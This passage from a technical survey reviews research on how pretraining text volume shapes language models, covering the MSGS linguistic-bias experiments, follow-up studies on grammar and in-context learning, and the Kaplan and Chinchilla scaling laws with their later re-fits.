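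A model that ignores adjectives may be unable to recognize them. To rule this out, Warstadt and colleagues added nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which only that feature separated the classes. If a model scored below 0.7 on a feature's control task, where 1 is perfect, they discarded its results for that feature.

The researchers had also dropped several linguistic features at the start because their models could not learn them. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the public RoBERTa, pretrained on 30 billion words, could detect. The remaining features are ones that smaller models had some chance of learning, so the early learning of features in MSGS may be less general than it looks.

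### The linguistic bias score

The labels in the test follow the linguistic rule, and the linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between those labels and the model's answers. Let *a* be the number of class-1 sentences that the model puts in class 1, *b* the number of class-1 sentences it puts in class 0, *c* the number of class-0 sentences it puts in class 1, and *d* the number of class-0 sentences it puts in class 0. Then:

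score = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

If a test has 50 sentences in each class, and a model labels 40 of the class-1 sentences and 10 of the class-0 sentences as class 1, then *a* and *d* are 40, and *b* and *c* are 10. The top of the fraction is 1,600 − 100 = 1,500, the bottom is √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 2,500, and the score is 0.6. In this example, a score of 0.6 means the model agreed with the linguistic rule on 80 of the 100 sentences.

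A score of 1 means the model followed the linguistic rule every time. Because the two rules disagree on every test sentence, a model that always followed the surface rule would score −1, and a model with no preference would score about 0. An average of 0 over many runs could come from models that mix the rules, or from some runs scoring near 1 and others near −1. Warstadt and colleagues plotted the whole spread of scores, which shows the difference.

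### Thirteen models and 3,471 runs

The team pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, drawn in the same proportions from Wikipedia and Smashwords, a site for self-published books. They trained 25 models on each of the three smaller corpora and 10 on the largest, with different settings, and kept the three with the lowest perplexity at each size, which left 12 models. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa, which Liu and colleagues had pretrained in 2019 on 160 GB of text, or about 30 billion words by the team's estimate.

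| Words of text | Parameters | Perplexity of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | 134 to 153 |
| 10 million | 125 million | 10.8 to 11.6 |
| 100 million | 125 million | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 3.8 to 4.3 |

(These perplexities measure how well a model fills gaps, so they are not comparable with those of models that predict the next token.)

The team fine-tuned each of the 13 models on nine control tasks and on four versions of each of 20 ambiguous tasks, trying three learning rates (which set the size of the adjustment at each step) on each. That gives 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 in all.

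The four versions differed in how much evidence they gave for the linguistic rule. One was fully ambiguous. In the others, the team replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training examples (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule, a method they called inoculation. If two models both follow the surface rule in the ambiguous version, the one that needs less evidence to give it up has the weaker surface bias.

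### Knowing a feature and relying on it

Most models, including those pretrained on very little text, scored close to perfect on most of the control tasks. However, models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks for adjectives and the control construction.

The fully ambiguous tasks gave a very different picture. All the models with 1 billion words or less mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic rule with some regularity, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. The inoculated versions show a more gradual change:

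| Words of text | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partway through the switch at 0% |

A model pretrained on 1 billion words needed between 10 and 30 disambiguating sentences out of 10,000 to prefer the linguistic rule. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that pretraining improves a model's linguistic bias mostly by teaching it which features matter, long after it has learned to recognize them.

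From 10 million to 100 million words, the best model's loss, calculated from perplexity, fell by 0.85, but both groups of models switched rules in the same range. From 100 million to 1 billion words, the loss fell by only 0.18 and the switch came earlier. The ranges are wide, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a large fall in loss doesn't necessarily bring a large change in which rule a model prefers.

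Results also depended heavily on which features a task combined. Most models chose a linguistic rule over sentence length, even without inoculation (training sentences that distinguish the two rules), but they were much more likely to rely on title case. When the task paired irregular verbs with title case, models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 inoculating sentences to reliably adopt the verb rule, while the public RoBERTa needed 10. When the surface feature was the word "the", only the public RoBERTa usually chose the linguistic rule without inoculation. An average over MSGS therefore depends on which surface features it includes, and a version with more tasks about length would make every model appear to prefer linguistic rules more strongly.

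Warstadt and colleagues noted that RoBERTa began to prefer linguistic rules when pretrained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, similar to the amount used for the first highly successful pretrained models, such as Google's BERT. They suggested that pretraining on less text might not help much in most applications, at least with the designs of the time.

### The companion study of grammar and common sense

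A few weeks later the same group asked what else a model learns late. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, took the same 13 models, added three with random parameters as a baseline, and measured them in four ways:

- **Classifier probing.** The researchers froze the model and trained a small classifier to read features such as parts of speech from its internal activity, on ten tasks.
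- **Minimum description length.** They estimated how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already had the model's internal activity. Easily read features need fewer bits.
- **Grammar judgments.** They showed the model pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked whether it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The test, called BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and the model gets no training on it.
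- **Fine-tuning.** They trained each model on five of the SuperGLUE tasks and scored it in the usual way.

The second method estimates the length of a message with two parts, a description of a classifier and a correction for each of its mistakes. The researchers split the labels into 11 portions, most of them about as large as all the earlier portions combined. They counted one bit per label for the first portion, since there are two possible labels and no earlier data to learn from. Then they trained a classifier on the portions so far, added its loss on the next portion to the total, and repeated this until the last portion. If a feature is easy to extract from a model's representations, the classifier learns it from few examples and the total stays low.

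The models learned much of their grammar early. On the probing tasks, the researchers estimated that a model gets 90% of the attainable improvement from fewer than 20 million words, and from about 10 million on the purely syntactic tasks. On BLiMP, 100 million words brought accuracy to within 9 points of human accuracy, and further text added only 6 points. Models learned subject-verb agreement mostly between 1 million and 10 million words, while questions and other sentences that link distant words took up to 100 million. Even the public RoBERTa never mastered certain subtle rules for quantifiers, such as the one that makes "Nobody ate at least two cookies" sound wrong.

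On the one probing task that depends on common sense, a version of the Winograd pronoun test, scores improved noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. On most of the SuperGLUE tasks, scores also rose fastest above 1 billion words, and with one possible exception they showed no sign of leveling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected models to keep improving on these tasks with 10 to 100 times more text. This is their most direct support for the first half of the forecast, and it concerns fine-tuned models.

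Some of the evidence is weaker than the curves suggest. The researchers rescaled most scores so that the best model, usually the public RoBERTa, scored 1, and then fitted a curve that has to level off. Such a curve can show that grammar improves little after 100 million words, but not where common sense stops improving, because only one model was trained on more than 1 billion words and the Winograd task is small and noisy.

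Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the delay in MSGS occurs because pretraining gradually makes features easier to use. If so, description length should keep falling after classifier scores level off. The two curves looked alike, so the test did not confirm this explanation. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that most of the change in description length came from the classifier's mistakes, so their method may not have separated how much information a model contains from how easily a classifier can use it. They left open two explanations for late gains on SuperGLUE: models need billions of words either to acquire common sense or to start using features they already have.

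### Distinct text or longer training

Zhang and colleagues noted that the RoBERTa curves conflict with the T5 team's result that a 220-million-parameter model did about as well after fine-tuning when pretrained on half a billion distinct tokens as on 34 billion. The two models differ in design, but their training schedules also differed. Every T5 model processed 34 billion tokens regardless of corpus size, while the RoBERTa models stopped early when they no longer improved, so those with small corpora usually had shorter runs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, within reasonable limits, the number of distinct tokens might matter less than the number of training steps.

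This leaves open whether more distinct text or more training explains the MSGS results. The best model on 10 million words had a limit of 10,000 steps with 512 examples per step, while the best model on 1 billion words had a limit of 31,000 steps with 4,096 examples, allowing about 25 times as much training. Two pairs of the selected models allow a fairer comparison, because the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models in each pair have the same limits. Ten times the text lowered perplexity from 4.61 to 4.25 in the pair with 31,000 steps of 1,024 examples, and from 4.99 to 3.93 in the pair with 100,000 steps of 512 examples, so more distinct text probably helped prediction. The pairs don't show whether it also changed which rule the models preferred, because Warstadt and colleagues reported preferences for the three models at each corpus size together.

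### From RoBERTa to T5 and GPT-3

The forecast extends a trend in one fairly small model to much larger models, and the argument for it has several weaknesses. The most important is that the evidence above 1 billion words comes from a single model, the public RoBERTa. It was the only one to prefer linguistic rules without seeing sentences that contradicted the surface rule. Up to 1 billion words, more pretraining text only reduced the number of such sentences that models needed to abandon the surface rule.

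The 30-billion-word model differed from the twelve smaller ones in more than the amount of text. Its corpus included news articles, stories and web pages, while theirs had only Wikipedia and books, and a different team trained it with different settings. The kind of text could matter. For example, a corpus full of headlines might teach a model that title case has little to do with a sentence's meaning, regardless of the corpus's size. The MSGS results can't show whether the kind of text mattered, because they include no 30-billion-word model trained only on Wikipedia and books.

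Chance could also matter, since the team had three models at each smaller scale but only one at the largest. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes 278 models that differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of their pretraining text. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on cases unlike the training examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pretraining loss only weakly predicted this accuracy (the correlation was −0.41), and scores on ordinary test cases did not show which models would do well. The researchers also combined the starting parameters of ten models with the text orders of the others, and found that neither predicted success by itself.

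*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) contains a similar result for models that learn English question formation from scratch. The training data allowed either a rule based on sentence structure or a simple rule based on word order. With 90% of the data chosen to favor the structural rule, three-layer networks all scored around 70% on the test cases that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and a few scored 0%. The larger networks were more likely to learn the structural rule, but not certain to. Another RoBERTa trained on the same 30 billion words might likewise have preferred linguistic rules much more or much less often.

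Only the models trained on 1 million words were smaller than the rest, so model size cannot explain the change between 10 million and 30 billion words. For the same reason, the experiment does not show how preferences change as models grow, so its results may not apply to GPT-3, which has 1,400 times as many parameters as RoBERTa.

Results from template sentences also may not apply to real tasks, which depend on mixtures of grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world. The team used templates to control exactly which rule fits which sentence, which is close to impossible with natural text. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged that models like the public RoBERTa still relied on surface cues when judging whether one sentence implies another, even though they preferred linguistic rules overall in MSGS. They thought models would need even more text to learn to prefer such complex features. That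 fits the forecast, but MSGS doesn't test it.

### What pretraining passes on to a new task

If pretraining works by teaching a model the features of a language, its benefits should depend on how well the pretraining text matches the task. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested this on SCAN and COGS, two sets of tasks in which a model must turn English into a formal code. In SCAN, for example, "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. The test cases combine familiar pieces in new ways. Orhan fine-tuned models with the T5 design after different kinds of pretraining, and trained the same networks without any. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SCAN, averaged over seven versions, and on the COGS test set.

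| Pretraining | SCAN, 220 million parameters | COGS, 220 million | SCAN, 3 billion | COGS, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 32.3 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Mostly English web text | 65.2 | 83.3 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 56.1 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 |
| Mostly computer code | 66.4 | 82.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Protein sequences | 32.5 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 0.0 |

Code and text in other languages helped about as much as English on COGS, so a good part of the benefit does not come from knowing English words. Even a model trained only to translate German into French improved on both tasks. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly hurt performance. The one clear exception was the larger network on SCAN, which did so badly without pretraining that almost any pretraining would have helped. Orhan concluded that the pretraining data must resemble the later task in some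 respects, if only loosely.

The benefits of pretraining were limited. On the version of SCAN that tests outputs longer than any seen in training, no pretrained model got more than 15% right. On COGS, every model pretrained on language or code scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, whatever its corpus, and having more than ten times the parameters made almost no difference. On another version of SCAN, pretraining lowered the smaller English T5's score from 67.6% to 55.2%.

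Orhan compared pretraining with no pretraining but did not vary the amount of pretraining text, so the results cannot show whether more would raise these ceilings. They do show that a model can benefit greatly from pretraining and still fail on some kinds of new cases.

### Two rules in a prompt

MSGS measured preferences during fine-tuning, but the forecast also covered few-shot learning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues applied the same design to prompts. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with 16 examples whose labels fit two rules. For instance, the positive examples might all praise films and the negative ones all criticize restaurants, so the labels could stand for opinion or for subject. The researchers then asked GPT-3 to label reviews that praised restaurants or criticized films, and counted how often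 its answers followed each rule.

The largest GPT-3 strongly preferred opinion to subject, length or punctuation. On tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether one implies the other, it tended to prefer shallow cues like shared words. Outside the opinion tasks, it followed the intended rule 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A version further trained to follow instructions reached 59.1%. Si and colleagues suspected that this extra training had exposed the model to similar tasks, though the two versions also differ in pretraining data.

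GPT-3's corpus was several times larger than RoBERTa's, so if the preference simply grew with more text, it should have been clearer in GPT-3. The weak preference for the intended rule on two-text tasks suggests that what RoBERTa learned about simple grammatical rules does not carry over to every kind of prompt. But prompts can be easily improved. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with descriptive words raised the base model's score by 11.9 points, almost as much as the 12.9 points gained by including examples that ruled out the wrong rule.

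Results on grammar tasks were also mixed. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave models up to eight examples of turning a statement into a question. In every example, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the right question. The test used sentences such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the right question starts with "Haven't" but moving the first auxiliary puts "Have" at the front. In a second task, models had to change past-tense verbs to the present.

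Most models did well on examples like those in the prompt but varied widely on the cases that tested generalization. Size did not explain the differences. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, did better than Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with half the parameters and an extra 500 billion tokens of code, did much better than Llama 2 on the question task and about as well on the tense task. Mueller and colleagues attributed much of the variation to the share of code in pretraining. CodeLlama had also processed more tokens and had extra training on solved examples, so code is the most likely cause but hasn't been proven to be. Mueller and colleagues also found, more tentatively, that one model trained with human feedback generalized worse than similar models without it.

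### Larger models from 2023 to 2026

Evidence on whether the preference for linguistic rules kept strengthening beyond 30 billion words is mixed, and the most direct test gives little support for it. That test comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train good models on no more text than a child hears, which included MSGS in its evaluation. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) also reports MSGS results for fine-tuned versions of two models outside the contest, the public RoBERTa and Llama 2. Llama 2 had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about fifty times as much text as RoBERTa. The table gives both models' linguistic bias scores on the six ambiguous tasks used, along with those of two contest entries pretrained on about 100 million words.

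| Linguistic feature | Surface feature | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction | Contains "the" | 0.46 | 0.93 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction | "The" before "a" | −0.58 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| "-ing" main verb | Contains "the" | −0.95 | −0.77 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| "-ing" main verb | "The" before "a" | −0.94 | −0.96 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective | Contains "the" | 0.36 | −0.19 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
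| Adjective | "The" before "a" | −0.57 | −0.74 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Average | | −0.37 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Llama 2 scored higher than RoBERTa on three tasks and lower on three, and both preferred surface rules overall. The BabyLM organizers also trained two small next-token models, one on 10 million words and one on 100 million, which averaged −0.45 and −0.39. Compared with Llama 2's −0.24, these scores suggest that the preference moves in the forecast direction but extremely slowly, since Llama 2 had more than ten thousand times as much text as the 100-million-word model and over 500 times the parameters.

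The contest's main results list higher MSGS averages, including 0.26 for Llama 2, but these can mislead. *Mini Minds* (2023), a report on one entry, counts 11 MSGS tasks in the contest. Only six are in the table above, and the other five appear to be control tasks, on which most models do well. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), a report on another entry, plots control and ambiguous tasks separately for this reason.

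The BabyLM score for RoBERTa also conflicts with the 2020 experiments, in which the public model usually preferred linguistic rules to the presence of "the". In the later test, it preferred two linguistic features to "the" but strongly preferred "the" to the third. Differences in the set-up could explain this. The organizers used six of the 20 tasks and left out sentence length, which favors linguistic rules. They also removed every example containing a word that was rare in their smallest corpus, and they used their own fine-tuning settings. These choices seem to change the score by at least as much as RoBERTa and Llama 2 differ, so neither model's average is a precise measure of its preferences.

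The two contest entries support the second half of the forecast better than Llama 2 supports the first. ELC-BERT changed the network so each layer receives a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and the Contextualizer changed the order and arrangement of the training text. Both averaged above zero with about a three-hundredth of RoBERTa's text. But both were inconsistent, and ELC-BERT scored −0.51 on a task where Llama 2 scored 0.93.

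Studies that follow one model through pretraining give more encouraging results because they avoid comparing different designs. *CxMP* (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish copies saved during training, on pairs of sentences built around particular grammatical constructions. It measured how much the model relied on shortcuts such as always choosing the nearest noun. This reliance was low early in training, rose, and then gradually declined toward the end. This resembles the pattern in MSGS, where models pretrained on a moderate amount of text favored surface rules and the model pretrained on the most text favored them less.

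Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied a different preference, for generalizing along categories. A person who learns that robins have a certain bone will more readily expect it in sparrows than in whales. To test this without relying on facts the models had already learned, the researchers invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree of categories, and gave those in the same category shared properties. They mixed sentences about the entities into the continued pretraining of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, another open family of models. The sentences gave one entity a property that they never gave its nearest relative. The induction advantage is the log-probability the model assigns to the relative having that property, minus the log-probability it assigns to the relative having a property from another category. An advantage of 0.69 means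 the model gave the related property about twice the probability.

The advantage generally grew with the amount of pretraining before the new facts were introduced, in both a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. But it shrank with model size. With the same invented facts, the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) generalized along categories more strongly than the largest (2.8 billion), and OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters did so more strongly than with 7 billion. Sobotka and colleagues think that larger models memorize separate facts so quickly that they have less need to group them, and they found that larger Pythia models did memorize faster and generalize more slowly. They used a small, tidy tree and repeated its facts in every training batch, so the effect of model size may differ for facts that appear rarely or in less orderly text.

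## 2020 to 2022: formulas for the value of more data, and the Chinchilla test

Warstadt and colleagues measured which rules a model prefers, but laboratories used loss to plan how much text to collect or how large a model to build. In January 2020, a group based mainly at OpenAI published formulas for loss in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The group trained next-token models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along smooth curves as the model, the corpus or the amount of compute grows. In 2022, a team at DeepMind revised the formulas and trained a model, Chinchilla, to test the revision.

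### What a doubling of the corpus buys

The 2020 curves are power laws, which means that each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. With *N* for the number of parameters, *D* for the number of tokens in the corpus and *C* for compute, they are:

loss = (constant / *N*)^0.076

loss = (constant / *D*)^0.095

loss = (constant / *C*)^0.050

The constants differ between formulas and depend on how the tokenizer splits text, so they have no deeper meaning. Each formula holds only when the other two quantities are plentiful.

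For the data formula, Kaplan and colleagues trained one model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the WebText2 web pages, ending each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling. *D* in this formula is therefore the amount of distinct text, and a run could read its subset several times.

An exponent of 0.095 means that doubling the corpus multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or 0.936, a cut of about 6%.

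| What grows | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut from ten times as much | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Distinct text | 6% | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | 1 million times |

Each doubling of the training text lowers the loss, but by a little less than the previous doubling, and each requires as much new text as has been used so far. If the loss starts at 3, the first doubling lowers it by 0.19 and the tenth by 0.11.

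Kaplan and colleagues also measured loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl pages, which the models had not trained on. It fell nearly in parallel with the loss on WebText2, with a small gap that barely grew. A model's loss on these other sources depended almost entirely on its loss on held-out WebText2, not on how long it had trained. These results support "improves generalization" in its most modest sense, better prediction of text from other sources.

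A larger model needs more text to avoid overfitting, but the amount needed grows more slowly than the model. By the 2020 fit, a model eight times the size needs about five times the text. For a model of 220 million parameters, the size Raffel and colleagues used in their T5 experiments, the rule gives about 7 billion tokens. T5 had done nearly as well on half a billion. Scores after fine-tuning are probably less sensitive than loss to a shortage of text, and T5 differs in design from the models used for the 2020 fit.

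### The advice to build larger models

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total compute is therefore *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best number of tokens as *C*^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and not quite double the tokens.

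This advice and the exponents apply to different situations, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they seem to conflict, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for size. The data exponent, 0.095, applies to a model that trains until it stops improving. The advice rests on a fit to models partway through training, in which the loss is the sum of a size term with an exponent of 0.077 and a training-length term with an exponent of 0.76. Doubling the training length cuts the second term by 41%, so it soon becomes negligible, and after that only a larger model helps.

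Developers followed the advice, and within two years models had grown to three times GPT-3's size with little change in the amount of text processed in training. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and processed 270 billion tokens.

### Varying size and text at fixed compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens.

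- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths, and for every level of compute they picked the run with the lowest loss.
- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each one they trained models of many sizes, giving each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley: small models lack capacity and large ones have read too little. The bottom of the valley marks the best size.
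- **A formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs.

The first method gave a best model size proportional to *C*^0.50, where *C* is training compute. The fixed-budget method gave *C*^0.49, and the formula gave *C*^0.46. If model size and training tokens both grow as roughly the square root of compute, a developer should double the tokens whenever the model size doubles. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and by this estimate a model of its size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens.

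Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules by training a model sized by each, using 10²¹ FLOP. The 2020 rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and their own rule gave one of about 2.8 billion. The smaller model, which was trained on more text, reached the lower loss.

### The formula, worked for Gopher and Chinchilla

The equation is:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss of a model with *N* parameters after *D* tokens of training. *E* is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, *A* / *N*^α, is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, *B* / *D*^β, is the loss added by limited training. *A* and *B* set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published *E* = 1.69,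 *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, so more training data could lower its predicted loss far more than more parameters could. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, while its additional data lowers it by 0.09.

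The returns still diminish. Doubling the tokens removes 18% of the data term, and halving the term takes 12 times as many tokens. For Chinchilla, one more doubling would lower the loss by only 0.03, or 1.5%. The 2020 formula gives 6%, but it has no floor and assumes that only the amount of text limits the model. Even with unlimited text, a model of Chinchilla's size would have a loss of 1.77, because the floor and the size term would remain.

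### Chinchilla's scores

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher (17% more by the 6*ND* estimate). The main few-shot test, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, with five solved examples in the prompt. Guessing gives 25%. Chinchilla got 67.6% right, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two, and did worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla did worse on four of those tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Formal reasoning may benefit more from a larger model than from more text, but a handful of small tests is weak evidence.

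Some of the other tests show how much the examples in the prompt contributed. RACE-h is the set of high-school English exam questions on which GPT-3 had done badly, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-h | a few | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
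| TriviaQA | 64 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 10.1 | 16.6 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| PIQA | 0 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on every few-shot test in the table, but it is less clear that Chinchilla learned more from the examples. Examples added 8.5 points for Gopher and 5.3 for Chinchilla on TriviaQA, and about 18 and 19 on Natural Questions. They helped Chinchilla much more than Gopher only on TruthfulQA. Most of Chinchilla's lead on factual questions was there without any examples, which suggests that the extra text mainly gave it more knowledge.

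This comparison is better evidence of the value of more text than the GPT-3 experiment, which varied only model size. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and a cut in size would not be expected to raise scores by itself. The gain must come from the additional tokens or from some other change in the training recipe, and those changes also had to make up for the smaller model.

Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into adjustments), stored its parameters at higher precision and split text slightly differently. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and precision gave a clearly lower loss than Gopher's settings, so they probably account for some of the improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at this scale. They also warned that test text might have leaked into the larger corpus, so they put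 more weight on tests like MMLU than on raw loss.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of more distinct text from the effect of processing more tokens, because both quantities rose more than fourfold. The two models were trained on MassiveText, a DeepMind collection of web pages, books, news and code. Chinchilla was trained on the main web portion 1.24 times, Wikipedia 3.4 times and the rest less than once, so about 1.27 trillion of its 1.4 trillion training tokens were distinct.

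### Why the two sets of laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 results to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a training run. The 2020 team had used the same long schedule for every model. A model measured partway through a run had not yet benefited from the lowering, so shorter training looked worse than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 procedure with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected it one step at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two corpora. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and tokens should grow at the same rate.

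| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2020 procedure | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule fitted to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had first found 0.88 and corrected it to 0.73 by estimating the effect of smaller batches.)

The final layer turns a network's internal activity into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count hardly changes the total for a large model but understates the total for the smallest by about 90%. During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises to its full value. In the 2020 procedure the warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should have trained. These models had to train on more text than was efficient to complete it,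 so the best number of tokens seemed to grow very slowly with compute. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens also gave small models too few weight updates.

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for little of the gap. Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and it reaches 0.50 in the last row of the table, where the learning rate was never lowered. Most of the disagreement came from small models that the 2020 team had trained or measured badly, and those errors carried over when the results were extrapolated to the scale of GPT-3. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the bias to small models and uncounted parameters, as well as to the missing floor in the formula for compute.

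### Re-fitting the constants

The DeepMind formula had errors too. Its published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 runs from the colors of the points in a published chart and refitted the equation. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also found that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, which one of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed. That early stop also explains why the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

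The new constants are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366. They bring the best ratio back to about 20. They also change the estimate of what more text is worth:

| | Published constants | Re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Gopher's data term | 0.251 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla's data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Gopher's predicted loss | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
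| Gain from doubling Chinchilla's tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Both versions predict nearly the same loss for Gopher, but the re-fit assigns more of it to the floor and about half as much to the shortage of text. Chinchilla's predicted advantage shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.03. This is a basic difficulty with such formulas, because many combinations of a floor and two slowly shrinking terms give similar totals over the range that researchers have the compute to test. Their predictions differ only beyond that range.

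Difficulty fitting scaling laws is common enough that *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review by a former OpenAI safety research executive, has a section on it, with a toy simulation. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that researchers differ in the equation they fit, how they train and how they search for the constants, and that any of these choices can change a study's conclusions.

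### Where the formulas stop

Weng describes the laws as essentially a guide to dividing scarce compute between model size and data. They predict average loss on text like the training corpus and have no terms for arithmetic, logic or any other named ability, so they could not have predicted how Chinchilla would compare with Gopher on specific benchmarks or in toxicity. Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, the same on PIQA, and lower in formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the two models produced toxic text at about the same rate.

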